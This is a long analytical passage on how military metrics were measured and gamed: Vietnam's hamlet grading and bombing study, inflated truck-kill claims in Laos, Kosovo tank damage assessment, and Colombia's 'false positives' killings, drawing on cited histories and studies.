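Pool and colleagues concluded that the security grades were reasonably reliable. They pointed out that all the ratings contained random error, which lowers any correlation between them. But the two figures of 0.53 are not independent, because the researchers chose their own ratings from within the range that the chiefs and villagers gave. The advisers also relied heavily on Vietnamese officials. Thirty of the 40 named the district chief as a source, and 18 named village or hamlet chiefs. An adviser who repeated what a hamlet chief told him would agree with the chief even if the chief was wrong.

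Advisers' grades were within one letter of villagers' in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, only slightly more than the 66.8 per cent expected by chance. The sample included no hamlets graded E or VC, because these were too dangerous to visit, so the test did not assess grades in the most contested places.

Some advisers had misread the rules. They gave hamlets an E for medical services because no mobile team visited, although the guidelines allowed credit for a government clinic within reach. In other cases the rules themselves were flawed. Advisers complained that the education indicator seemed to require a government school, so a hamlet with a good private school could still get a poor grade.

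The study concluded that the system was sound for the whole country and down to the district level, but not reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. Both conclusions can hold because errors in individual grades can cancel when the grades are averaged, as errors could in the national body count. If the errors are random, the typical error in an average of 49 hamlets is a seventh of the error in a single grade. But errors that all advisers share do not cancel, and the advisers were consistently more optimistic about development than the other observers.

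The study seems to contradict Moïse on deliberate inflation, since it found no sign that advisers raised their grades as their tours went on. But the fieldwork took place in 1967, when only 4 of the 18 provincial headquarters in the sample put definite emphasis on the report. Pool and colleagues warned that advisers might interpret more emphasis from above as a call to show progress.

### A formula the advisers could not see

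*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) recounts that two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match actual conditions. The United States then hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure. The new version was tested in the second half of 1969 and came into use in 1970, so the improvement in grades between those two Januaries may partly reflect the change of method.

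Under the new version, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and most quarterly. According to Bithorn, the questions included whether the hamlet had a market, whether it had a government-appointed chief, and whether residents who were likely Viet Cong targets slept at home at night. Advisers still reported the facts but no longer decided the hamlet's grade.

A computer in Saigon did that. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, and calculated a score for each. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely, then revised their probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule:

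P(grade, given the answer) ∝ P(grade) × P(answer, given the grade).

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that likely targets sleep at home in 90 per cent of A hamlets, 70 per cent of B, 50 per cent of C, 30 per cent of D and 10 per cent of E. If the adviser answers "yes", the probabilities of the five grades become 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. The computer then takes the average score, with 5 points for an A and 1 for an E:

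5 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.04 = 3.8.

It rounds this to 4, which is a B. Three additional favourable answers with the same probabilities would raise the score to 4.6 and the hamlet's grade to an A. The method counts each answer as separate evidence, so the score would rise just as much if all four questions were about the same thing.

The designers got the probabilities from a survey of officers in the field. The officers' estimates differed widely, and the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Dell and Querubin, who found memos about this process in an uncatalogued collection, call the formula's details arbitrary, but they also find that large changes in the score went with real changes in security. The new system still relied on judgement, but it replaced the judgement of an adviser who might have visited the hamlet with the average judgement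 of officers who had probably never seen it.

### Two hamlets, one grade

The computer next combined the 19 scores, two or three at a time, until a single grade remained. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

Averaging can give hamlets with opposite problems the same grade. In a simplified example, two imaginary hamlets each have one score for security and one for development. No guerrilla has entered the first for a year, but it has no school, clinic or market, so it scores 5 for security and 1 for development. The second has all three, but guerrillas enter every night to collect taxes, so it scores 1 for security and 5 for development. Both average (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and get a C. A planner who sees only the grades cannot tell which hamlet needs soldiers and which needs a teacher and a nurse. With the rounding, a hamlet that scores 5 and 2 also gets a C.

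RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation that the items had in common. Two grades per hamlet would therefore have kept most of that information. The computer did calculate separate military, political and economic scores, but headquarters circulated these only as national and provincial trends, and planners received just the overall grade for each hamlet. A 1971 revision gave the economic submodels less influence, so the grade reflected security more closely, but it still combined security and development.

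### What secrecy prevented

The people who answered the questions did not know the probabilities in the formula, which were classified. Nobody saw the exact scores either, because the computer rounded them without printing or saving them first. An adviser who wanted to raise a hamlet's rating from B to A therefore could not work out which answer would do it.

This appears to have worked. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the exact scores from the original answers and the probability tables. They found no bunching of hamlets just above the thresholds or shortage just below, as there would have been if advisers had been inflating scores to move hamlets into a higher rating.

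Their test cannot detect a cruder method, making every answer slightly more favorable. An adviser did not need to know the formula to expect a hamlet with a resident chief to score higher than one without. David Donovan, who saw the system in use during his tour in Vietnam, claimed in a memoir that advisers inflated their answers over time to feign progress, and that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily or left them to subordinates. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, since scores tended to fall over the period they studied. But scores could have fallen despite inflation if conditions were worsening faster than advisers admitted.

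Secrecy also limited advisers' ability to correct errors. Under the old system, they could change a hamlet's grade if they thought it was wrong, but now they could only correct an answer, with no way to check whether it was used sensibly in the formula.

### Bombing by rounding

Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of these in advance under a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning an aircraft to a target, but the military streamlined this process as the air war grew. Planners considered the hamlet's grade along with the positions of friendly troops, enemy movements and the goals for the region.

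Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding had created something close to an experiment. A submodel score of 4.4999 was rounded down to 4 and a score of 4.5001 up to 5, which could change the overall grade. A planner could therefore see two nearly identical hamlets graded B and A. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it. Before the computer assigned the grades, the two groups had been bombed about equally and were similar in most other ways.

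In the quarter after grading, the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. The 1969 trial provides a good check, because the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners. Hamlets on the two sides of a threshold that year did not differ significantly in later bombing. The grades also did not lead commanders to favour either side of a threshold when sending ground troops in the next quarter, so any later difference between the two groups probably came from the bombardment.

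To find the effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin in essence divided one gap by another:

effect of bombing = (gap in the outcome) / (gap in bombing).

Between grading and the American withdrawal, hamlets just below a threshold were bombed in a share of months 4.4 percentage points higher than hamlets just above it. The study's estimate implies that they were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village. Each additional point of bombing therefore raised the chance of a squad by about one point. At that rate, going from no bombing to the average, 26 per cent of months, would raise it by about 27 points. The other effects were calculated in the same way.

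| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Households take part in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

Bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was supposed to protect. Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the insurgents' gains did not come merely from the Viet Cong moving fighters in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin think grievances over civilian deaths were the most likely reason, although they do not rule out economic damage. They also found that bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely.

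None of this required advisers to cheat. Even an accurate grade measured only how insecure a hamlet was, and planners needed to know whether bombing would make it safer. Hiding the formula protected the grade from one kind of manipulation, but it did not make the grade a sound reason for using force. Because the score included political and economic questions, a hamlet near a threshold could become a more likely target because of an answer unrelated to guerrillas.

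### How far the result reaches

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 27-point figure is extrapolated from an observed gap in bombing one-sixth as large, on the assumption that every month of bombing does as much harm as the first. The economists' standard errors give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points for the guerrilla squads. The estimates for attacks and civic organisations fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

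The results also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and those strikes may have had different effects. About four-fifths of the hamlets in the comparison were near the line between A and B or between B and C, and only 3 per cent were near the line between D and E, so the study mostly concerns places that the government already held fairly well. The study cannot fully separate the effects of bombs from those of shells, because the HES questionnaire recorded them together.

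Many of the outcomes come from the HES questionnaires themselves, so biased reporting could have distorted the results. Advisers might have reported more Viet Cong activity in bombed hamlets to justify the bombing, or less to show that it was working. But military records show that American troops later operated and attacked more often near heavily bombed hamlets, and in surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism. South Vietnamese staff kept filling in the questionnaires for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security did not change significantly.

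Dell and Querubin cite a different result from Chechnya, where Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled. The Vietnam findings therefore do not show that bombardment always strengthens insurgents. A planner in 1970 could not tell from a hamlet's grade which result to expect.

### The case for another HES

Bithorn, a US Army major who had commanded a company in Afghanistan, wanted the coalition there to adopt a system like HES. He complained that the coalition measured progress mainly by enemy attacks, which could fall because insurgents were avoiding battles they would lose. HES at least collected data on schools, taxes and local government, for every hamlet and over several years. He did not think HES was perfect, but he cited Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the Vietnam War for the Defense Department and concluded that detailed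 analysis and independent reports confirmed the HES data.

Robert Komer, the first head of the agency that ran the system, was more cautious. In a passage Bithorn quotes, he warned that the data gave only indirect evidence of what people in the countryside thought of the government or the Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin report that Daddis thought MACV's failure to interpret its data was especially clear in HES. During the Afghan war, the RAND analyst Ben Connable went further and proposed an alternative to centralised scoring.

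These arguments partly address different questions. Thayer's evidence and Dell and Querubin's study, which would have been impossible without the answers, support collecting them but not combining them into one grade. Bithorn, however, also wanted the results to feed a "decision support tool" for commanders. He wrote three years before Dell and Querubin published their findings on what happened when commanders in Vietnam used hamlet grades to plan air strikes.

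## Truck kills, decoys and damage assessment from the air

North Vietnam moved supplies through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and rivers hidden by jungle. Advisers could visit the hamlets they graded in South Vietnam, but the Americans trying to cut the trail had hardly anyone on the ground. They depended on electronic sensors and aircrews both to find trucks and to report what became of them. In the dry season of 1970–71, aircrews reported destroying 16,226 trucks on the trail, but other evidence suggested that the enemy had lost about 6,000.

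### From sensor to truck kill

Igloo White was the code name of a system of sensors that aircraft dropped on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, eventually about 20,000 of them. Correll's *Igloo White* traces the project to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's search for an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. Seven air campaigns, all named Commando Hunt, used the system between late 1968 and the spring of 1972.

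*The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history, describes how the system worked. Seismic sensors in the ground and acoustic sensors hanging in the trees picked up the vibration and noise of passing trucks. Aircraft circling nearby relayed the signals to a computer at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha worked out a convoy's direction and speed from the order in which the sensors in a string went off. The unit passed the convoy's position to an aircraft or an airborne controller. The crew then looked for the trucks, fired and reported the result. The best-equipped aircraft was the AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with cannon, an infrared sensor and a low-light television camera.

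In a variant called Commando Bolt, crews could attack without seeing any trucks. The computer predicted when a convoy would pass a given point, and fighter-bombers bombed that point, often at night or through cloud. General Slay, head of operations at the Seventh Air Force, which directed the campaign, later doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck".

Even a confirmed kill did not show that the sensors had helped. In March and April 1971, crews acting on Task Force Alpha's advisories reported 1,885 trucks destroyed. CHECO (2020), a study written by the Air Force's wartime history programme soon after the campaign and since put online, points out that nobody knew how many trucks the same crews would have found without the advisories.

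### What counted as a destroyed truck

AC-130s accounted for 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged in 1970–71. For most of that season, AC-130 crews reported a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre round hit it, even if the truck didn't catch fire or explode. If a round landed just short, they reported the truck as damaged. According to CHECO, no higher headquarters had ordered the use of this rule. It came into use in late 1970, along with a new type of ammunition that crews expected to wreck any truck it hit and do considerable damage up to 30 feet away.

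Near the end of the campaign, the Air Force tested the assumption at Bien Hoa, in South Vietnam, by having gunships fire at standard American trucks. Near misses caused no significant damage except flat tyres. Some direct hits did only damage that a mechanic could easily repair, and even a truck that burned for some time was not always a total loss. The Seventh Air Force then told crews to report a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned after the hit.

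It also estimated what the gunships would have reported under the new rule. Trucks destroyed fell from 10,112 to 4,595, and trucks damaged rose from 2,629 to 6,137. More than half the reported kills had therefore depended on the old definition. The crews may have reported their hits honestly, since the old rule counted hits as kills. Nalty quotes a wing commander who vouched for his crews' claims because "if the thing didn't blow or burn" it did not count, but the AC-130s had used a looser standard.

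By then, people deciding what to buy had seen the figures. The Department of Defense's *Air Operations in Southeast Asia* (1971), a paper for the White House, credited the AC-130 with 9.54 trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie, against 0.30 for the F-4 fighter-bomber, and estimated the cost of two options that included six more AC-130s. After the correction, trucks destroyed per AC-130 sortie fall from 7.7 to 3.5, still about ten times the F-4's figure for trucks destroyed or damaged. But a planner who relied on the uncorrected figure would have needed more than twice as many sorties as expected to destroy a given number of trucks.

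### More trucks than the enemy had

Nalty and CHECO give these claims for the four dry-season campaigns.

| Dry season | Destroyed | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 4,356 | 1,653 | 6,009 |
| 1969–70 | 6,428 | 3,604 | 10,032 |
| 1970–71 | 16,226 | 4,700 | 20,926 |
| 1971–72 | – | – | 10,689 |

The Defense Department believed that North Vietnam's transport system in Laos had 2,500 to 3,000 trucks at any one time. If the 1970–71 claims were right, American aircraft had destroyed the whole fleet at least five times in seven months, and the North Vietnamese had replaced it each time.

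Intelligence analysts in Washington had long expected exaggeration. A CIA memorandum refers to "the inflation known to exist in pilot reporting", and the CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* gives the formula that analysts used to correct for it:

effective losses = 0.75 × trucks reported destroyed + 0.25 × trucks reported damaged.

For the calendar year 1971, when the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged, the discount formula gives about 15,250 trucks destroyed. For the 1970–71 dry season it gives about 13,300, more than twice the 6,000 that other evidence suggested. A fixed discount also does not adjust for changes in the counting rule. When gunship crews began to count every hit as a kill, three-quarters of the resulting increase in reported kills remained in the discounted total.

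The estimate of 6,000 was based on road sensors, which detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos from North Vietnam than returning. Analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that the enemy had taken from its existing stock. North Vietnam's request for 5,000 to 6,000 trucks from its allies for the following year suggested a similar number. Nalty warns, however, that North Vietnam may have ordered trucks in 1971 to prepare for the 1972 offensive rather than to replace past losses.

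The Seventh Air Force had already objected to this kind of estimate. After the 1969–70 season, the Air Force's Pacific headquarters noted that at most 2,100 more trucks had entered Laos than had left, though crews claimed to have destroyed about 6,300. The Seventh Air Force replied that much of the traffic used roads without sensors. CHECO saw that this defence also weakened the Air Force's evidence that the bombing worked, which was the low count of trucks leaving Laos for South Vietnam. If the sensors missed many trucks entering Laos, they could also miss many leaving it.

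Photographs supported the crews' claims even less. In 1969–70 a reconnaissance wing received requests to check 4,747 claimed kills and got good pictures of most of the sites. It confirmed 171, or 3.6 per cent. CHECO's notes cite an October 1970 letter from Colonel James Tilton on the results. The wing's commander accepted that some coordinates were wrong, foliage hid some wrecks and the enemy moved others under the trees. The low rate therefore does not show that the other claims were false, but the commander thought the wing should have confirmed far more despite these problems.

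### How much still arrived

Aircraft attacked trucks to reduce the supplies reaching enemy forces in South Vietnam. During the first campaign, analysts estimated the cargo lost by assuming 2.09 tons for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each truck damaged, and they added further tonnages for fires and explosions. At those rates, the difference between the crews' claims for 1970–71 and the Air Force's revised totals of about 11,000 trucks destroyed and 8,000 damaged is about 9,200 tons. That is more than the 7,070 tons the Air Force thought had got through Laos during the season.

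The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), a memorandum for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, called the assumptions behind such conversions "questionable, though necessarily arbitrary". The Seventh Air Force had calculated a body count by assuming that bombing killed 5 per cent of the soldiers travelling down the Trail, then adding estimates for drivers, gunners and cargo handlers. It arrived at 20,723 dead in 1968–69, but later stopped trying to produce such a count.

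The figure of 7,070 tons came from a separate calculation. Analysts counted the trucks that passed sensors near the exits from Laos, subtracted those that crews claimed to have destroyed between the sensors and the border, and added a small amount for river traffic. The result was about 12 per cent of the 60,518 tons that had entered. But any inflated claim of trucks destroyed near the border lowered the estimate, as did any road the Americans had not found. River traffic made up less than 1 per cent of the estimate, although the enemy had hundreds of boats. Around Chavane, 25 miles from South Vietnam, sensors detected about 5,000 more tons entering than leaving. The enemy may have lost or used some of it, but the rest could have been waiting to cross the border.

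Senior officials later gave very different estimates. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, thought about a quarter of the supplies had reached the troops in 1970–71. Thomas Thayer, the Defense Department analyst who had endorsed the hamlet data, suggested that more than two-thirds had got through over the war as a whole. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. The estimates may differ partly because the officials had different periods in mind.

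The CIA called the Air Force's method a "numbers game" and argued that the bombing could be judged only by enemy activity in South Vietnam. That measure was closer to the aim of the bombing, but it did not establish why activity changed. Defense Department reviewers could not tell whether the North Vietnamese were avoiding big battles because they lacked supplies or because they were waiting for the Americans to leave. They needed few supplies in either case. Sceptics in Washington put the requirement in the South at ten to fifteen truckloads a day.

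### Tanks and decoys in Kosovo

NATO faced a similar problem in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo without sending in an army. As the bombing ended on 10 June, the Pentagon put Serbian losses at about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars.

That summer, a team searched the places where pilots had reported hits and compared what they found with cockpit video, reconnaissance pictures and witnesses' accounts. General Wesley Clark, NATO's military commander, presented the results in September. Pilots had reported 181 strikes on tanks, which the team sorted as follows.

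| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a successful strike on a tank | 93 |
| Repeat strike on a target already counted | 19 |
| Strike on a decoy | 9 |
| Not enough evidence to confirm | 60 |

At the sites, investigators found only 26 wrecks that they classed as tanks, and 12 of those were self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that the Air Force had suppressed its investigators' account of finding 14 wrecked tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces on the ground. The Pentagon answered that wrecks were only part of the evidence, because the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles before the team arrived.

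The official and press figures differed so much mainly because they measured different things. Clark's figure of 93 tanks covered strikes with some supporting evidence, and some of those tanks may have been repairable. Newsweek's figure of 14 covered only wrecks still in place weeks later, which leaves out any that the Serbs had towed away. The number of tanks destroyed probably lies between the two.

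The Serbs built decoy guns out of logs and old truck wheels, and a false bridge out of plastic sheeting. Decoys attracted much attention but accounted for only 5 per cent of the reported tank strikes, about half as many as double counting. Their true share may have been higher, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes could also have hit decoys that the Serbs later removed. The largest doubt concerns the 93 successful strikes, because the team could match few of them to a wreck.

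All three errors had occurred in Laos or were possible there. The gunship rule counted hits as kills. Crews sometimes attacked derelict trucks, which other crews might already have claimed, and the enemy could repair a "destroyed" truck and lose it again. Road sensors also counted the same truck repeatedly. Captain Eugene Taylor checked four nights of data from March 1971 and found that at least 40 per cent of the detections were repeat counts of trucks from the same night. Nalty thinks the North Vietnamese may also have deceived the sensors by playing recordings of truck noise, though he cites no confirmed case.

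Each error needs a different check. Firing at real trucks showed what a hit does, but not whether two crews had claimed the same truck. Analysts need to match the time and place of each claim to find duplicates, and neither check would identify a convincing dummy.

### When the same sensor checks the result

In Laos, people still decided when to attack, but by 1971 Task Force Alpha was calling for some strikes based only on sounds from groups of acoustic sensors it had begun to drop near suspected depots. Planners had previously required a photograph or a sighting before a strike. They ended this requirement because a reconnaissance flight either found the enemy, which made the sensors unnecessary, or warned them that an attack was coming.

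Suppose a microphone picks up an engine, bombs fall and the noise stops. The bombs may have destroyed a truck, but they may instead have hit a decoy tape player or broken the microphone, or the driver may have switched off the engine. Silence is therefore little evidence of a kill, and a computer that counted it as one would raise its score each time a decoy or another enemy trick worked.

The chance that a false target survives both the first detection and a later check is

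P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first was wrong).

If 10 of every 100 engine noises picked up by a microphone are recordings and the same microphone checks them, it will very probably be fooled again, and nearly all 10 will pass as trucks. If the check uses an infrared camera that mistakes a tape player for a truck one time in five, about 2 will pass. The gain from a second sensor depends on it failing for different reasons from the first. A dummy truck with a fire burning inside it might fool both an infrared camera and a pilot.

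The AC-130s' videotapes provided a partial check on the crews' reports. They let someone outside the crew judge a strike, as Ukraine's points scheme for drone units now requires, but they came from the same infrared and television sensors that the crews used to find their targets. Fires and explosions blinded those sensors just when they were needed to show the damage. Interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and even those were not necessarily kills.

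The whole campaign had the same weakness, because the road sensors that helped to decide where aircraft attacked also measured how much traffic survived. Aircraft could place them only along roads the Americans knew about, so a truck that moved to a hidden road lowered the count just as a destroyed one did. When tracking tonnage, analysts assumed that any truck that did not promptly leave a sector had unloaded or been destroyed. One newer type of sensor, which detected the ignition of petrol engines, could not detect diesel vehicles, according to *Igloo White* (1971), a wartime Air Force report.

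In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery that the sensors had largely missed. General Lucius Clay, who then commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, asked how this had happened. An analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, replied that the sensors had worked but had been wrongly assumed to cover the whole road network. An autonomous weapon that identified a target with its camera and then used the same software to record the kill would have the same weakness. Its reported accuracy would show only that the software's record of the kill was consistent with its earlier identification of the target.

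### Second sources and the time they take

A year before the invasion, Kissinger's staff prepared questions for him about the conflicting supply estimates. *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community* (1971) includes questions about how the figures differed between sensors, intercepted messages and other sources, and how reliable each source was, alone and combined with the others. Comparing sources can expose errors that no single source would reveal, but it takes time, and in Laos the evidence did not last. The photographic programme of 1969–70 took pictures on a daily schedule, which gave the enemy time to drag trucks under the trees.

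In 1971–72 the Air Force shortened the delay by keeping a reconnaissance jet in the air near the Trail, ready to photograph where a gunship had attacked. That season it credited the AC-130s with 4.55 trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie, down from 9.72 the year before. Better checking and the stricter rule probably explain part of the fall. But anti-aircraft missiles had driven the gunships from some of the busiest roads, and convoys had begun to travel at dusk, when the gunships' sensors worked badly.

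American doctrine now divides battle damage assessment, the military term for judging the results of a strike, into three phases. In the first, analysts assess the physical damage to the target, often from one source, such as the weapon's own video. In the second, they use other sources to judge whether the target can still function. In the third, they judge the effect on the larger system to which the target belonged, such as a supply network. The first assessment may be ready within hours, but the others can take days or longer. A commander who attacks again before they are ready may waste the strike on a wreck or a dummy, but waiting may let a damaged target escape. In Kosovo, fourteen weeks passed between the Pentagon's first totals and Clark's.

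Dividing the work this way lets a commander act on a provisional figure, as long as somebody corrects it later. After the Bien Hoa test, the Seventh Air Force published its lower estimate of the gunships' kills in its campaign report but left the official total of destroyed trucks at 16,226.

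## Colombia's "false positives" killings

Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Officers called a good result a "positive", and Colombians came to call these murders "false positives". The army usually had a body to show, often with a weapon beside it, whereas American analysts doubted many of the truck kills reported in Laos because they could not find the wrecks.

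When Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, Colombia had been fighting left-wing guerrillas for decades, chiefly the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC). Under his security policy, the armed forces grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade, and soldiers received new rewards for fighting the guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) studied whether those rewards had encouraged the murders.

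### Staging a combat death

Soldiers abducted their victims or lured them to remote places, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Acemoglu and colleagues quote. The soldiers killed them there, put weapons on the bodies and reported the deaths as combat kills. They typically chose people they knew were not guerrillas, such as petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill, presumably because few people would ask what had happened to them.

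Some of the staging was careless. The magazine Semana published pictures of one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with spare ammunition inside his boot. Soldiers placed dead men's fingers on the triggers of guns that forensic tests later showed had not been fired.

Captured weapons were a useful check on the body count in Vietnam, but not in Colombia, where the soldiers claiming a kill supplied both the body and the weapon. A soldier who had witnessed as many as 25 of these cases said that units kept weapons from earlier operations off the books, or bought them illegally, and planted them on the dead.

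The murders were therefore both false reporting and gaming. The body count was correct, but soldiers lied about who the dead were and had killed them to make the lie convincing. An inspector could confirm that a man was dead and that a gun lay beside him, but someone had to find his family or employer to learn who he had been, and test the gun to learn whether there had been a fight.

Requiring a body without checking whose it was may even have made things worse. Norman Schwarzkopf could satisfy his superiors in Vietnam by reporting 250 made-up deaths, and the false report itself killed nobody. A Colombian officer had to produce a body, so faking a combat kill required someone to die.

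### What a kill earned

Many of the rewards were informal. One soldier told Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, that his unit got 15 days' leave for a kill, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays. Others received medals, promotions or places on training courses. The army sent one sergeant involved in the murders to the United States for a course on human rights, and he resumed the killings when he returned.

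In November 2005 the defence ministry also issued a secret order, Directive 29, that set payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them. It allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit on the number for ordinary guerrillas. The same soldiers could decide that a man was a guerrilla, kill him without a superior's prior approval, and then produce the intelligence to justify the killing.

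A 2006 presidential decree offered bonuses of up to twelve months' salary for operations of national importance, but only to very senior people. Acemoglu and colleagues do not think the decree directly caused the murders.

Directive 29 rewarded captures too, so money alone doesn't explain why commanders preferred kills. One soldier testified that his brigade commander had told subordinates, "you talk to me about killings". A civilian who was captured rather than killed could have contradicted the report by telling a judge that he was not a guerrilla.

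A colonel named Borja, who led a special unit, confessed to 57 of these murders. He said his brigade's commander, also a colonel, wanted the brigade to top the army's list by number of rebels killed, set targets for kills and advised subordinates on claiming rewards for murdered civilians. Officers who missed their quota lost their posts. A general then took over the brigade, investigated its unusually high number of kills and dismissed Borja. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. Some of that fall may reflect fewer genuine operations, but the general's scrutiny evidently reduced the count substantially.

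### Counting the victims

The best-known figure comes from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal set up under the government's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In its first estimate, JEP (2021) found that at least 6,402 people were killed this way between 2002 and 2008. The tribunal reached that number by comparing several sources. Sur's *El asesinato de civiles por las fuerzas armadas en Colombia* notes that these included the attorney general's office, which had reported far fewer victims over a longer period.

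The tribunal always treated the number as provisional, as JEP's *Auto OPV 305* (2024) describes it. It later widened the period and cross-checked more databases, raising the total to 7,837, according to Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*. El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reported that the tribunal added another 124 people in November 2026.

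According to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026), the tribunal's analysts compiled the new total by merging the available official and private databases, removing errors and duplicates, and adding evidence from 1,018 reports and 801 voluntary statements. Every victim in the total is identified by name.

| Victims | Years | What the figure counts |
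|---|---|---|
| 6,402 | 2002–2008 | the tribunal's provisional estimate of 2021 |
| 7,961 | 1990–2016 | named victims in the merged databases |
| 2,702 | 2002–2008 | deaths for which the tribunal has established time, place and manner |
| 2,248 | 1998–2014 | victims reported by the attorney general's office |
| 1,513 | 1988–2011 | victims recorded by CINEP, a Jesuit research centre |

These figures differ partly because they cover different years and use different standards of proof. The 2,702 established deaths are a minimum for 2002 to 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007.

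None of these totals shows what share of the army's reported kills was false. On the Caribbean coast, JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of the combat deaths that 19 units had reported between 2002 and 2008. Of 796 deaths, 604 were unlawful, or almost 76 per cent. That rate can't be generalized to the whole army, because the region was one of those the tribunal had singled out for investigation.

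Uribe and his allies called the tribunal's 2021 announcement a witch hunt. *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda* (Panza, 2026) reports that Uribe again defended his record when the total rose in April 2026. He spoke of careless supervision that might have made abuses easier, and mentioned only one case that pointed to criminal responsibility. He also acknowledged that soldiers from a battalion in Ocaña had murdered peasants, and said he had denounced the crime at once.

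The larger disagreement is over whether the murders were policy. Arias Henao, in an academic article on the tribunal's work, concludes that there was no state policy behind them. The tribunal found a "de facto policy" between 2005 and 2008 of treating combat kills as the main sign of success. They could both be right, because the tribunal's finding is about how the army measured success, and a government can reward kills without ordering anyone to murder civilians.

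### The tribunal's judgments

In September 2025, the tribunal issued its first sentence for the killings, against former members of the La Popa battalion who had accepted responsibility for 135 murders committed between 2002 and 2005. Sur's *Más allá de sus contradicciones, la JEP avanza en lograr justicia* reports that it gave them eight years of restorative work, such as building a mausoleum and helping with community projects. Some of their victims were guerrillas executed outside combat, which is also a war crime. The sentence became final in July 2026, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026).

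Two more judgments followed that autumn. Colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, a former commander of the same battalion, received six years and three months in detention after accepting responsibility for 38 killings, according to *Los falsos positivos en el Batallón La Popa* (Montes Arias, 2026). On 13 November the tribunal sentenced five former soldiers for crimes against 35 victims in the municipality of Dabeiba, according to El Espectador's *JEP emite tercera sentencia* (2026).

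Six days later the tribunal accused ten retired generals of being among those most responsible for the spread of the murders between 2005 and 2008. It called on seven of them to accept responsibility. The other three, including the former army commander Mario Montoya, had repeatedly said they would not, so the tribunal sent their cases to its prosecutors for adversarial proceedings.

### When murder pays

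Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a model of an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas, *T*, or into murdering civilians, *F*. Headquarters cannot see either one. It sees only

score = *T* + α*F*,

where α is the extent to which a murdered civilian passes as a guerrilla. If local investigators and judges expose every case, α is 0. If they expose none, it is 1.

This example illustrates the model with invented numbers. Suppose the officer gains *r* for each point of score and loses ½*T*² + ½*F*² + ½*TF* through his efforts. The last term means that doing more of one activity makes the other harder. With *r* = 1, his best choices are as follows.

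| | Fighting, *T* | Murder, *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts expose half the cases (α = 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Courts expose none (α = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When the courts expose no murders, the officer's score is a third higher even though he fights a third less. Doubling the reward *r* doubles every effort in the table. With the better courts, this increases only the fighting, but without them it also doubles the murders.

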